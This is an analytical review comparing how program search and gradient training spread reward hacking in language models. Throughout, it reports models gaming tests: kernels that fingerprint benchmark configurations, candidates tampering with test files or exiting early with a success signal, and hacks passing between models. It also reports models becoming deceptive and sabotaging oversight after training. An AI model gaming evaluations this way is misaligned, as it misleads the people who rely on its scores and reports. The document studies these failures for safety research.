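The kernels come from two suites of tasks for Apple's GPUs. Metal-Sci has 10 tasks, mostly from scientific computing, such as simulating a fluid or the gravity between many bodies. Metal-ZK has 12 tasks from cryptography, many of them building blocks of zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on the tasks separately and completed 65 runs in total, 30 in Metal-Sci and 35 in Metal-ZK.

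Each run starts from a working kernel. In every round, the model receives the task description, its latest attempt, the best kernel so far and detailed results, and writes one new kernel. The evaluator compiles the kernel and times it on a few configurations, typically three, which set parameters such as the problem size or the prime number used in the arithmetic. It expresses the kernel's speed on each configuration as a fraction of the most the hardware could achieve, and the search score is the geometric mean of these fractions. A wrong result on any configuration makes the score zero.

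The new kernel replaces the current best only if it scores higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego scores the surviving kernel once on a held-out configuration. The model never sees any results from that configuration.

The prompt gave the models the scoring formula but did not suggest gaming it. The task descriptions required kernels to read values such as sizes and primes at run time and handle whatever values they received.

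Gallego counts a run as a win if the final kernel is at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel on the measured configurations. Of the 53 wins, 37 also cleared that margin on the held-out configuration. The other 16 (30%) failed to transfer, meaning the kernel was wrong, slower than the starting kernel, or less than 5% faster on that configuration. Failure rates were similar in the two suites: 9 of 32 wins failed to transfer in Metal-ZK and 7 of 21 in Metal-Sci.

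### How the winning kernels failed

Gallego's audit distinguishes four failure modes and a benign category. The speeds below are multiples of the starting kernel's speed.

| What went wrong | Wins affected | Example | Speed, measured configurations | Speed, held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected branch: fast code for the measured configurations, slow code for others | 9 | Opus 4.7, sumcheck | 8.14 | 0.90 |
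| Broken branch: wrong code that no measured configuration runs | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, lookup argument | 36.5 | wrong result |
| Leaked test: special code for a held-out configuration that the task description revealed | 4, counted as transfers | GPT-5.5, Kyber transform | 3.92 | 4.08 |
| Overfit strategy: a method that suits only the measured data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, bucket scatter | 6.87 | 1.02 |
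| Benign: the hardware leaves no room to go faster | 2 | Opus 4.7, wave equation | 1.26 | 1.00 |

Most neglected branches involve what Gallego calls fingerprinting, in which the code checks which configuration it is running on and acts accordingly. GPT-5.5's kernel for a three-dimensional Fourier transform had fast code for particular sizes and a far slower method for the rest. It ran at 2.95 times the starting kernel's speed on the measured sizes and at 0.23 times on the held-out one. All nine kernels in this group gave correct results on the held-out configuration, so a held-out test that checked only correctness would have passed them, but eight were slower than the kernel they started from.

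Two of the nine, both by GPT-5.5, had special code for grid sizes such as 256 and 1,024. One stated reason was that "the benchmark sizes are already known". Gallego caught them because the held-out grids measured 192 and 1,536 cells on a side, which aren't powers of two and might have been harder to guess than a size like 512.

Broken branches arise differently. In the lookup task, every measured configuration used one prime and the held-out configuration used another. Gemini wrote code for both, but a constant in the code for the held-out prime was off by 5 in about nine billion. GPT-5.5 wrote the correct constant on the same task, and its kernel ran 27.2 times as fast as the starting kernel on the held-out configuration. The search never ran the code for the held-out prime, so the constant had no effect on the score, and selection neither favoured the mistake nor could remove it.

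A strategy can overfit without checking the configuration. The bucket-scatter task sorts items into buckets, and in the measured data the items spread evenly. Gemini's kernel gave each bucket a single worker. In the held-out data about 38% of the items fell into one bucket, so one worker had to handle all of them and nearly the whole gain disappeared. Opus used a different data structure that also assumed an even spread, and its speed-up fell from 8.36 to 1.18. That still counts as a transfer because it is above the 1.05 threshold.

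The scoring formula can encourage this kind of overfitting because a geometric mean rewards relative gains wherever they are easiest to achieve. Opus's kernel for the Ising model, a model of magnetism, was 4% slower than the starting kernel on the two larger measured grids, yet its overall score rose by a factor of 1.13. That implies a gain by a factor of roughly 1.6 on the smallest grid, which was enough for the kernel to be promoted.

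The audit counts neglected and broken branches as gaming, so 11 of the 16 failures were gamed, 3 were overfit and 2 were benign. The headline rate of 30% includes all 16, so it overstates gaming among the failures. It also omits four kernels that used leaked information but passed the held-out test. With those four added, 15 of the 53 winning kernels (28%) had a neglected branch, a broken branch or code for a leaked test, while 33 transferred without any of these problems.

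Special code for particular configurations isn't a fault in itself. On a hashing task, Opus wrote and tuned separate code for each of the three sizes named in the task description, and the result transferred with a modest gain of 1.06.

A language model, Claude Fable 5, graded the cases. It had to cite specific code and measurements for each verdict, and Gallego reviewed the grades. A second model graded 21 cases without seeing the first model's grades. The two models agreed on the exact category in 15 of these cases and on whether the case was gamed or benign in 18. Claude Fable 5 belongs to the same model family as one of the proposers, so the code it cited is more important than its verdicts.

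### Removing the leaked information

Three of the twelve Metal-ZK task descriptions accidentally mentioned the held-out configuration, and Gallego used these leaks for a controlled test. Each model ran each of the three tasks twice from scratch, once with the original description and once with the revealing details removed.

The original descriptions revealed the held-out configuration, and four of the nine winning kernels contained code written for it. When the descriptions no longer revealed it, none of those four model and task pairs produced such code, but one other kernel did. On a task that chains hash computations, GPT-5.5 covered the held-out width of 32 bytes because that width is a published standard. It tuned the code for every width, and the kernel transferred well. Hiding a test configuration therefore protects it only if a model can't guess it from public knowledge.

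The effect on transfer is less clear. Seven of nine kernels passed the held-out test with the original descriptions, and eight of nine passed without the leak. Gallego highlights GPT-5.5 on the Kyber transform, a step in a standard encryption scheme, where held-out speed fell from 2.31 to 0.68 once the description no longer revealed the second prime. But on the same task, Gemini's held-out speed rose from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus went from a wrong result to 2.29. With only one run for each combination, some of these swings are probably due to chance variation in the code the models wrote. The comparison is good evidence that the leak caused the special code, but much weaker evidence that the code caused the pass.

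### Two hard cases

In one round of the sumcheck task, Opus added a branch for d = 2, where d is the number of tables the kernel multiplies together. Its explanation began "Specialize the d=2 fast path (the benchmark case)". Every measured configuration had d = 2. On the held-out configuration, which had d = 3 and a different prime, the final kernel ran at 0.90 times the starting speed.

The phrase shows that Opus had identified what the evaluator measured. The task description also required the kernel to handle other values of d, so the model had been told that those values mattered. These facts satisfy most of the definition of a represented gap, but there is no evidence that Opus neglected the other values because nobody would measure them. The general code gave correct results, the model described the change openly, and a programmer asked to speed up a benchmark could have written the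 same comment in good faith.

The description included a rule against compiling configuration values into the code as constants. The kernel satisfied this rule by reading d at run time, but it then branched on the value. Gallego takes this as a sign that rules in a prompt don't prevent fingerprinting, because a rule about how code is written leaves other ways to get the same effect.

A repeat run suggests that the comment mattered less than it seems to. When Gallego ran Opus on sumcheck again, the winning kernel had no branch for d = 2. Instead, Opus had sped up multiplication for the measured prime and left it unchanged for the other prime. The held-out speed was 0.89, almost the same as before. Gallego attributes the failure to the task and the selection pressure rather than to one lucky run, but the model's habits clearly matter too, because GPT-5.5 faced the same task and pressure and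 its kernel ran 4.28 times as fast as the starting kernel on the held-out configuration.

The other hard case has no such comment. The task was carry-less multiplication, an operation used in cryptography that Apple's GPUs don't support directly. Opus rewrote a shared routine to look up intermediate results in a small table, and the kernel became 2.10 times as fast. Each thread used the routine three times in the measured mode but 15 times in the held-out mode, where the tables no longer fitted in the processor's fastest storage and the kernel ran at 0.34 times the starting speed. The code contained no new branch, and the model's reasoning over all ten rounds never mentioned the held-out mode.

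This is the best example of a loss that nobody intended, although a model's written reasoning may leave things out. It may not count as gaming. The first grader classed it as fingerprinting because the code compiles differently, and so behaves differently, depending on the configuration. The second grader called it overfitting, which seems the better description because the code never identifies the configuration. The graders disagreed in the same way about Gemini's sumcheck kernel. If both cases are reclassified as overfitting, the number of gamed failures drops from 11 to 9.

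The carry-less case also shows the limits of inspecting code. Gallego recommends searching the code for branches that test configuration values. This takes little effort and finds explicit fingerprinting, but it finds nothing in this kernel. The problem appeared only when the kernel was run in the held-out mode. Opus failed to beat the starting kernel in the single repeat run, so the result hasn't been reproduced.

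### How far the kernel results reach

Gallego presents the work as evidence that the failures exist and of how they arise, and doesn't claim a precise rate. Each pair of task and model had one run of 10 to 15 rounds, all on the same type of chip. If the 53 wins were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be about 20% to 44%, but the models shared tasks, so the true uncertainty is larger. The rate also depends on the held-out configurations. Gallego chose many of them to expose particular kinds of hard-coding, so users with more typical needs might see fewer failures.

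It is also unclear how much of the gaming comes from selection. Gallego attributes it to selection pressure alone, but each run scores only 10 to 15 candidates, so selection has little chance to find rare accidents. The 65 runs generated between 650 and 975 kernels, and at least 15 had one of the gamed features, a rate of at least about one in 65. Some later cases are copies of code in earlier kernels, since each prompt includes the best kernel so far. Still, the proposers seem to write such code readily when they can see which configurations count.

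Gallego doesn't report a version of the loop that kept kernels at random or hid the scores from the model. Such a version would help separate the proposer's effect from the effect of selection. The study does show that gaming requires neither a malicious user nor an instruction to cheat. It doesn't show whether the models would have fingerprinted the tests on a first attempt, before any selection.

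Extending the kernel results to agents is a further inference. Gallego expects the same failures wherever solutions are code that can detect the test conditions. An agent's scaffold fits that description if, for example, its prompts or routines can depend on the format of benchmark questions. But a language model inside the scaffold may handle an unfamiliar format by itself, while a kernel can only run the code it has. Agents might therefore lose less performance outside the measured conditions, or they might find more ways to recognize a test. The kernel data don't show which is more likely. Gallego also proves bounds on how far feedback can inflate a score, which are relevant to the later discussion of how many candidates a search tries.

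### Reports from AlphaEvolve users

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from longer searches. The study followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly modify a program to raise its score. A user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function, and the system may then generate tens of thousands of programs.

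Bäuerle and colleagues report that reward hacking was a frequent failure but give no rate. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Another described a program that defined its own list type and changed how its length was calculated. AlphaEvolve can't change the evaluation function, so a trick like this has to work through what the program returns. An evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets whatever number the program set. This report later discusses searches that edit code meant to stay fixed.

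Of the cases described here, the redefined list comes closest to a knowingly faked result, because it is hard to think of an ordinary mathematical reason for changing what length means. But the account is one user's description, without the model's reasoning or the program's history. A model may have planned the trick, or it may have produced an odd data type for some other reason and selection then kept it. The word "cheating" doesn't show which happened, because people use it for any result that scores well and turns out to be useless. Participants also tended to judge progress from scores and pictures, since the programs often ran to more than 1,000 lines.

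DeepMind's team had added a language model that checks each experiment in advance for known kinds of reward hacking. Bäuerle and colleagues consider this check effective against common problems, but new hacks emerged during the searches. Users typically ran a short experiment, found the loophole, rewrote the evaluation and started again.

Some of the imprecision came from users' efforts to help the search. One mathematician wanted to cover every point in a set with as few planes as possible, but the search stalled because nearly every attempt earned the same score. The obvious remedy was to give partial credit for covering most of the points. The mathematician objected that covering 99% is a very different problem from covering 100%. A team member suggested a high penalty for any points left out, so that complete solutions would still rank first. Partial credit can guide a search, but it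 also creates a new way to score well without solving the problem.

A second report, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The search generated and scored about 2,500 designs. The final design had a weighted test error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the probe the search started from.

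The gain is real but smaller than the scores during the search had suggested. Kramár and colleagues think a large early improvement came from randomness. A probe's accuracy varies with the random numbers that initialize its training, so some designs ranked highly because their random numbers happened to be favorable. They reduced the problem by training each design several times with different random numbers. Part of the shortfall may also come from the test data, which were deliberately different from the data that guided the search.

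The same team encountered what they call "(unintentional) reward hacking" in a separate search to improve a prompt that generates jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with harmful requests. Some candidates produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers running the target model. These crashes scored well because the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. Counting it as a failure largely fixed the problem.

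The search can exploit this flaw without anyone understanding it. If longer jailbreaks crash the server more often, a search that keeps whichever jailbreak scores higher will drift towards longer ones. A model could equally have noticed the rule and aimed for crashes, and the published account doesn't include the reasoning that would show which happened. Even when such text exists, it can be a poor guide to why a program scores well. In the probe search, late programs had comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one prompt had asked for crazy suggestions.

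Optimizers exploited badly specified objectives before language models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and colleagues, collects anecdotes from researchers in evolutionary computation and artificial life, and Gallego cites it among earlier records of such exploits. Programs in evolutionary computation traditionally changed through random mutation and recombination, so there was no proposer that could have planned an exploit. When a language model proposes the changes, the same outcome no longer rules out planning.

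### Could selection favour deceptive agents?

A stronger claim is that selection produces agents that deceive their evaluators. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) lists "deceptive evolution" among seven ways in which repeated self-modification can worsen security problems.

Selection favours deception only if deception raises the search score. An agent that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards scores the same as one that always behaves well, so ranking by score gives it no advantage. It can survive only by chance or because it is better in some other respect. Concealment, however, can raise the score. If an evaluator penalizes the shortcuts it detects, a candidate whose shortcut goes undetected keeps the extra score and avoids the penalty. Selection then favours hidden shortcuts over visible ones, whether or not anyone meant to hide them.

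In one case study, Lin and colleagues tested Hermes, an open-source assistant that turns its experience into reusable pieces of code called skills. A component named the Curator merges skills from several agents. It checks their syntax, formatting and documentation, but not what they do. The researchers planted a harmful but tidy-looking skill, and it persisted in all three repetitions on the route where Hermes writes skills automatically. This shows that a superficial check lets a disguised harmful skill through. Because the researchers supplied the skill, the result doesn't show that selection would create one, or that a deceptive skill would outcompete an honest one.

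Gallego's neglected branches are better evidence for one part of the claim, because nobody planted them and the programs behave differently when the evaluator is measuring them. That difference in behavior is their only resemblance to deception. The code for unmeasured configurations was simply slow and served no other purpose, and a kernel has no beliefs about an observer.

Lin and colleagues also argue that selection can remove safety checks without any deception by the agents. Checks on inputs, outputs and permissions take time and sometimes block an action that would have completed a task. If the score rewards speed and success but not safety, agents without those checks will tend to score higher, and a long search may gradually remove the checks. How fast this happens depends on how much the checks lower the score. Selection would act only weakly against a check that lowers the score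 by less than the usual variation between runs.

A direct test of selected deception would start with agents that contain no planted payload and penalize misconduct that the evaluator detects. An independent monitor, whose findings don't affect the score, would track whether total misconduct falls over the generations or only the part that the evaluator detects.

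## Selection compared with gradient training

Most experiments on reward hacking in language models concern reinforcement learning rather than searches over programs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an evaluator scores the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The algorithm uses a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the expected score fastest. A search over agent designs relies on the same kind of score but usually leaves the weights unchanged. This difference affects how likely a shortcut is to become dominant and how hard it is to remove afterwards.

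### One shortcut under each process

Suppose a model attempts a programming task eight times. Seven are genuine attempts that fail. The eighth ends the test run early with a signal that means success, so the evaluator records a pass.

A search keeps the eighth attempt, the only one that passed, and discards the rest. The model that wrote it hasn't changed, and would write the same shortcut about as often given the same prompt.

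A training algorithm uses all eight scores. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), used in several experiments described below, the trainer compares each score with the group's average. If only the shortcut passes, the average is 0.125, so the shortcut is 0.875 above average and each failure is 0.125 below. The update makes the shortcut's text more probable and the failures' text less probable, in proportion to these differences. The updated model then writes the shortcut slightly more often in the next batch of attempts, which gives the next update more shortcuts to reward.

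Training pushes less strongly towards the shortcut when honest attempts also succeed. If four of the other seven attempts had solved the task, the average would be 0.625, and the shortcut would be only 0.375 above it, the same as each honest solution. If all eight had passed, their scores would be equal and there would be no update. Training therefore pushes hardest towards a shortcut on tasks that the model can't yet do. A search is also most vulnerable to shortcuts on these tasks, because no honest candidate matches the shortcut's score.

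Rewarding successes also narrows what a model does. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research that separated the effects of rewarding successes and penalizing failures. Rewarding successful samples concentrated the model's output on a few behaviours, while penalizing failures spread probability over alternatives that the model hadn't sampled. Rewarding an early shortcut can therefore make the model less likely to try legitimate approaches that would have worked later.

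### What selection and repeated updates do to a rare shortcut

Let p be the probability that any one candidate from the proposer contains the shortcut. The winner of a search is one of its n candidates, so it can contain the shortcut only if at least one candidate does:

$$\Pr(\text{winner has the shortcut}) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np$$

A shortcut that the proposer writes once in a million candidates has at most a 0.1% chance of winning a search over 1,000. The bound assumes that p stays fixed during the search. It also stops limiting the chance of winning once n exceeds 1/p, as in the earlier example of a one-in-1,000 exploit and 10,000 candidates.

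An idealized training algorithm draws two attempts, takes the one with the higher score, and adjusts the model until its output has the same distribution as those winners. One round nearly doubles the probability of a rare shortcut that always wins. The second round starts from the changed model and nearly doubles it again. After k rounds, a single attempt by the trained model scores as well as the best of 2ᵏ attempts by the original. A shortcut that starts in one of every 1,000 attempts appears in about 3% after five rounds, 64% after ten and 98% after twelve.

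A search over 4,096 candidates would be just as likely to return that shortcut. But the search would produce one bad program, while the trained model would write the shortcut in 98% of its later attempts. Real updates are smaller and noisier than this. Neither process can favour a shortcut that never appears among its samples.

### KL divergence as a measure of pressure

Researchers who compare the two processes need a common scale for how hard each one optimizes. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized distribution of outputs, π, has moved from the original one, π₀:

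$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the optimized system concentrates on outputs that the original rarely produced. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For picking the best of n independent outputs, usually called best-of-n sampling, the divergence has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the original model's outputs that score below a given output. For a random output, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while for the best of n its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. Therefore

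$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. If the candidates had been independent draws, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 would correspond to 3.4 nats and FunSearch's 2.5 million to 13.7, about four times the divergence for roughly 30,000 times as many candidates.

The formula assumes that no two outputs have the same score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as an upper bound instead of an exact value, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes examples in which the true divergence levels off while the formula's value keeps rising. Ties are common when the score comes from tests. If one candidate in 50 gets the top score, the true divergence cannot exceed log 50, or 3.9 nats, however many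 candidates the search generates.

By the same reasoning, making a behaviour certain requires a divergence of at least log(1/p), where p is the behaviour's original probability. That is 6.9 nats for a one-in-1,000 shortcut and 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million shortcut. This minimum applies to both training and selection. A divergence limit below this minimum stops the shortcut from becoming certain, but the shortcut may still become common.

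### The overoptimization curves of 2022

The best-known comparison of the two methods is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used language models of the GPT-3 generation to study how the true quality of responses changes as a system optimizes harder against a reward model. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers replaced them with ratings from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

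In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the score starting at zero, the fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly overoptimization erodes it. Each method has its own values of α and β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gradually and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak, if the formula holds that far out. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction with runs up to n = 60,000.

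Best-of-n both improved and overoptimized at smaller KL divergences than gradient training did. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, whereas each training step starts from the model that the previous step produced, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may come from changes that don't affect the reward model's score, such as a change in style. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

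Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when their gold scores were plotted against their proxy scores. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gain in gold score, but it peaked at a higher gold score. Neither comparison suggests that selection harms true quality less than reinforcement learning does.

### What the 2026 re-examination changes

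Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a proxy learns from M comparisons and the optimized system may diverge by K nats, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

Intuitively, the data limits how much optimization can improve quality because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Even a method that learned everything possible from them could do no better than pick the best of those 2M. If quality is normally distributed, the expected quality of the best of N draws grows only as √(2 log N).

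The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, the researchers found the best gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the proposed curve explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The evidence for the square root was clearer with the larger proxies.

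How much optimization is worthwhile depends on how much the evaluator has learned. For best-of-n, the number of responses worth drawing grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons the evaluator was trained on. Drawing more risks overoptimization with no prospect of a much better result.

The law also held for a second method, exponential tilting, which gives each response a weight that increases exponentially with its proxy reward. In theory, this is the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The gap between methods in the 2022 study may therefore come from the path of real training rather than its theoretical endpoint. However, Aouad and colleagues only reweighted existing responses. They didn't train a model against the proxy or test the law on human preferences.

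### Why these curves may not describe agent searches

The number of comparisons used to train a reward model has no obvious counterpart in a test suite. More comparisons give the model more information about what people prefer, but adding tests doesn't fix a flaw in the code that scores them.

A reward model tends to be slightly wrong about very many responses, and the published curves average over many prompts, so quality declines smoothly. But if a flaw in test code gives full marks to a rare program, quality drops suddenly, as in the earlier one-in-1,000 example.

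Best-of-n in these experiments chooses a new response for every prompt, so it can exploit a different error on each one. An agent search chooses one program for the whole task set, so errors confined to a few tasks affect it less, but a flaw that affects every task can raise the winner's score as much as in best-of-n.

The qualitative warning does carry over. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, notes that drawing more responses can make it easier to find ones that exploit the reward model's errors. This follows from the number of draws, whatever kind of evaluator ranks them.

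### What a search leaves behind

A search ends with a program that people can read. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve to write programs that construct grids of zeros and ones. Each grid had to contain as many ones as possible, but no three rows and three columns could meet only in ones. The researchers printed seven of the winning programs exactly as the search produced them. Two of the seven do little more than output a finished grid.

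Storing the answer in the program is legitimate here, because the grid is the result and anyone can check it exactly. In a benchmark of problem-solving agents, a stored answer would be a shortcut, but someone reading the program could find it and delete it. Deleting it would not change the Gemini and Claude models that wrote the programs.

This advantage has limits. The carry-less multiplication kernel described earlier failed even though it contained no suspicious branch. Deleting a program also doesn't change the model that proposed it. When Gallego repeated the sumcheck search, the same model wrote a different kernel with nearly the same weakness.

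### What training leaves behind

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for measuring how training changes a model's behaviour. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. The training reward depends only on whether the test passes, while a separate check records whether the expression is correct.

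Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then took the models that hadn't cheated, fine-tuned them on 15,599 worked examples by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every example that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by tampering. After this preparation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate rose from near zero to 96.3%. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

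The selection step introduced the shortcut by keeping every example that passed a flawed test, without ranking them. Fewer than 200 bad examples were enough for training to amplify the shortcut.

The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, where the share of apparently successful solutions that involved cheating rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models had learned to cheat by editing files, but on HumanEval they copied expected values from the visible tests into their code. Khalifa and colleagues interpret this as a general disposition to exploit tests. Another language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial.

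Penalizing tampering during reinforcement learning reduced the rate of cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Cheating in the original environment stayed near zero only when the researchers removed the bad examples and repeated the training from the fine-tuning stage.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether first training a model to behave well prevents it from learning to hack evaluations. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow written rules, including one against ever gaming an evaluation, and then trained it on programming environments that rewarded hacking. They measured hacking on held-out tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by hacking the test or writing special code for it. Without the rules, the model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of these tasks, but only slightly on two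 others. Models trained on the rules also learned to hack, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their hacks.

### From hacking to wider misconduct

More worryingly, a model that learns to cheat on tests may also become deceptive in other ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) followed a model of the o3-mini family that learned to hack unit tests during reinforcement learning. As training progressed, the model became more deceptive about its tool use and more likely to sabotage oversight, while both tendencies declined in a comparison model.

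The effect varies greatly between models. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They used open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Some models learned about three specific hacks from their prompt, some from synthetic documents during earlier training, and some from both.

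Most of the models learned to hack, but the wider effects were inconsistent. Overall misalignment scores in the runs that Golechha and colleagues highlight ranged from 2.3% to 14.8%. The highest score on any single evaluation was 71%, for a model that framed a colleague, but another model that had learned to hack scored 0% on it. Two models also became more misaligned after training on the synthetic documents, before reinforcement learning began, so hacking can't explain that part of the change.

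In many of these experiments, researchers deliberately taught models about hacks or chose environments with known loopholes. The results are better evidence of what can happen after a model learns to hack than of how often models learn to hack in ordinary training.

### How a hack can pass between models

Learned hacks can also spread to models that nobody trained to hack. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave small open models documents about a testing system, then trained them by reinforcement learning with an evaluator that had known flaws. One model, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mainly learned to add a configuration file that reports failing tests as passed, and another, based on Gemma-3-12B, mainly learned to end the program early with a success signal.

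The researchers then showed other models some of the passing programs, taken from different tasks, as references. They counted a new program as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed evaluator and failed a stricter one. With ten references from the Qwen model, the rates were:

| Model that saw the references | Submissions that were confirmed hacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% |
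| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |

Most of the open models stayed near zero. The early-exit trick spread less than the configuration file, reaching 28% at most. The file may have spread more easily because it looks like reusable test equipment.

Program search with an archive resembles this experiment, because the model is also shown earlier programs that scored well and is asked to write new ones. The weights stay the same, but the prompt can sharply raise the probability of a shortcut, so the bound np no longer applies with the original p. The next section covers how this pressure adds up over generations.

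A hack that spreads through examples should still be easier to remove than one in the weights, since deleting the examples removes their influence. It may also fade without intervention. When Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues passed programs along a chain of models, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks across the full task set, but on tasks that a model could rarely solve honestly, the hacks often persisted and sometimes became more common. Code review reduced the number of hacks that got through, but reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

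### Proposers that have learned from rewards

Selection and training are harder to separate in practice, because developers commonly use reinforcement learning on programming problems before a model serves as a proposer. The model then brings any habit of gaming tests into the search. In a hypothetical case where training had raised the probability of a shortcut from 0.1% to 5% per candidate, the chance of finding it among 80 independent candidates would rise from 8% to 98%. Such habits might help explain why Gallego's kernel searches produced gamed code after so few rounds.

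Some systems also train a model while the search is running. The FunSearch variant in the earlier table of candidate counts does this, as does *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), which uses a small model. In *PACEvolve++* (2026), the trained model proposes hypotheses, judges whether they are new and chooses which changes to try, while a stronger model with fixed weights writes the code. The work is split because a good idea can score badly when the code has an error, which makes the score a noisy signal for training a single model to do both jobs.

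When a program scores highly by using a shortcut in these systems, the search can keep the program and the update can make similar proposals more likely. An adviser could learn to favour ideas that lead to code exploiting an evaluator flaw, without writing any of that code itself. This tendency would be in the adviser's weights, so reading the winning program might not reveal it.

*PACEvolve++* is designed to keep the adviser from settling too early on a few high-scoring attempts. This might slow the spread of an early shortcut, but one that keeps earning top scores would still spread. Removing it would mean discarding the adviser's trained weights as well as the program. That is easy if the adviser served a single problem, but a bigger loss if its owners plan to reuse it.

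### Is selection the milder process?

Selection has a milder effect on the model than gradient training does, provided the search doesn't train its proposer. Ranking programs can't make the proposer cheat on unrelated work later, whereas the training experiments show that rewarding a model for hacking can.

The claim that selection is less likely to deliver a shortcut is harder to defend. Current agent searches do test few candidates. The Darwin Gödel Machine had 80, while the Countdown experiment presented 4,000 problems five times, with several attempts each, giving the model at least 20,000 chances to find a hack. But agent searches are this small only because agents are expensive to evaluate, so searches over ordinary programs don't have the same protection.

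Selection is more dangerous than training when a shortcut appears only once. A search over 1,000 candidates will always return a single perfect-scoring exploit if no other candidate scores as high. In training, one rewarded exploit among 1,000 attempts causes only a small update, and the model may never write it again. In the Countdown experiment, six of the eight models never developed a habit of using the shortcut through reinforcement learning alone. Training is more dangerous when the shortcut recurs often enough for the updates to accumulate.

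The evidence on gradient training is also stronger than the evidence on selection. Researchers have trained models in environments with known loopholes, measured true success separately, and tested the trained models on new tasks. Gallego's kernel study is the closest equivalent for agent searches, but it had no planted loophole with a known starting probability and no matching training run. A fair comparison would use the same model, flawed evaluator, and number of attempts for both processes, and would measure true success with a strict grader that influences neither. Until someone runs that comparison, the lower number of reported failures in agent searches is weak evidence that selection is safer.

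## How the number of candidates and the archive change the risk

Agent searches score few candidates, but the number scored is only one way in which a search can be large. People often describe a search by the size of its archive, and that phrase can refer to any of four quantities:

- Candidates scored: the programs that received a search score. This number limits how many chances the search has of coming across a rare shortcut.
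- Candidates kept: the programs that stay in the archive as parents or examples.
- Rounds of feedback: the times that earlier scores influenced what the proposer wrote next.
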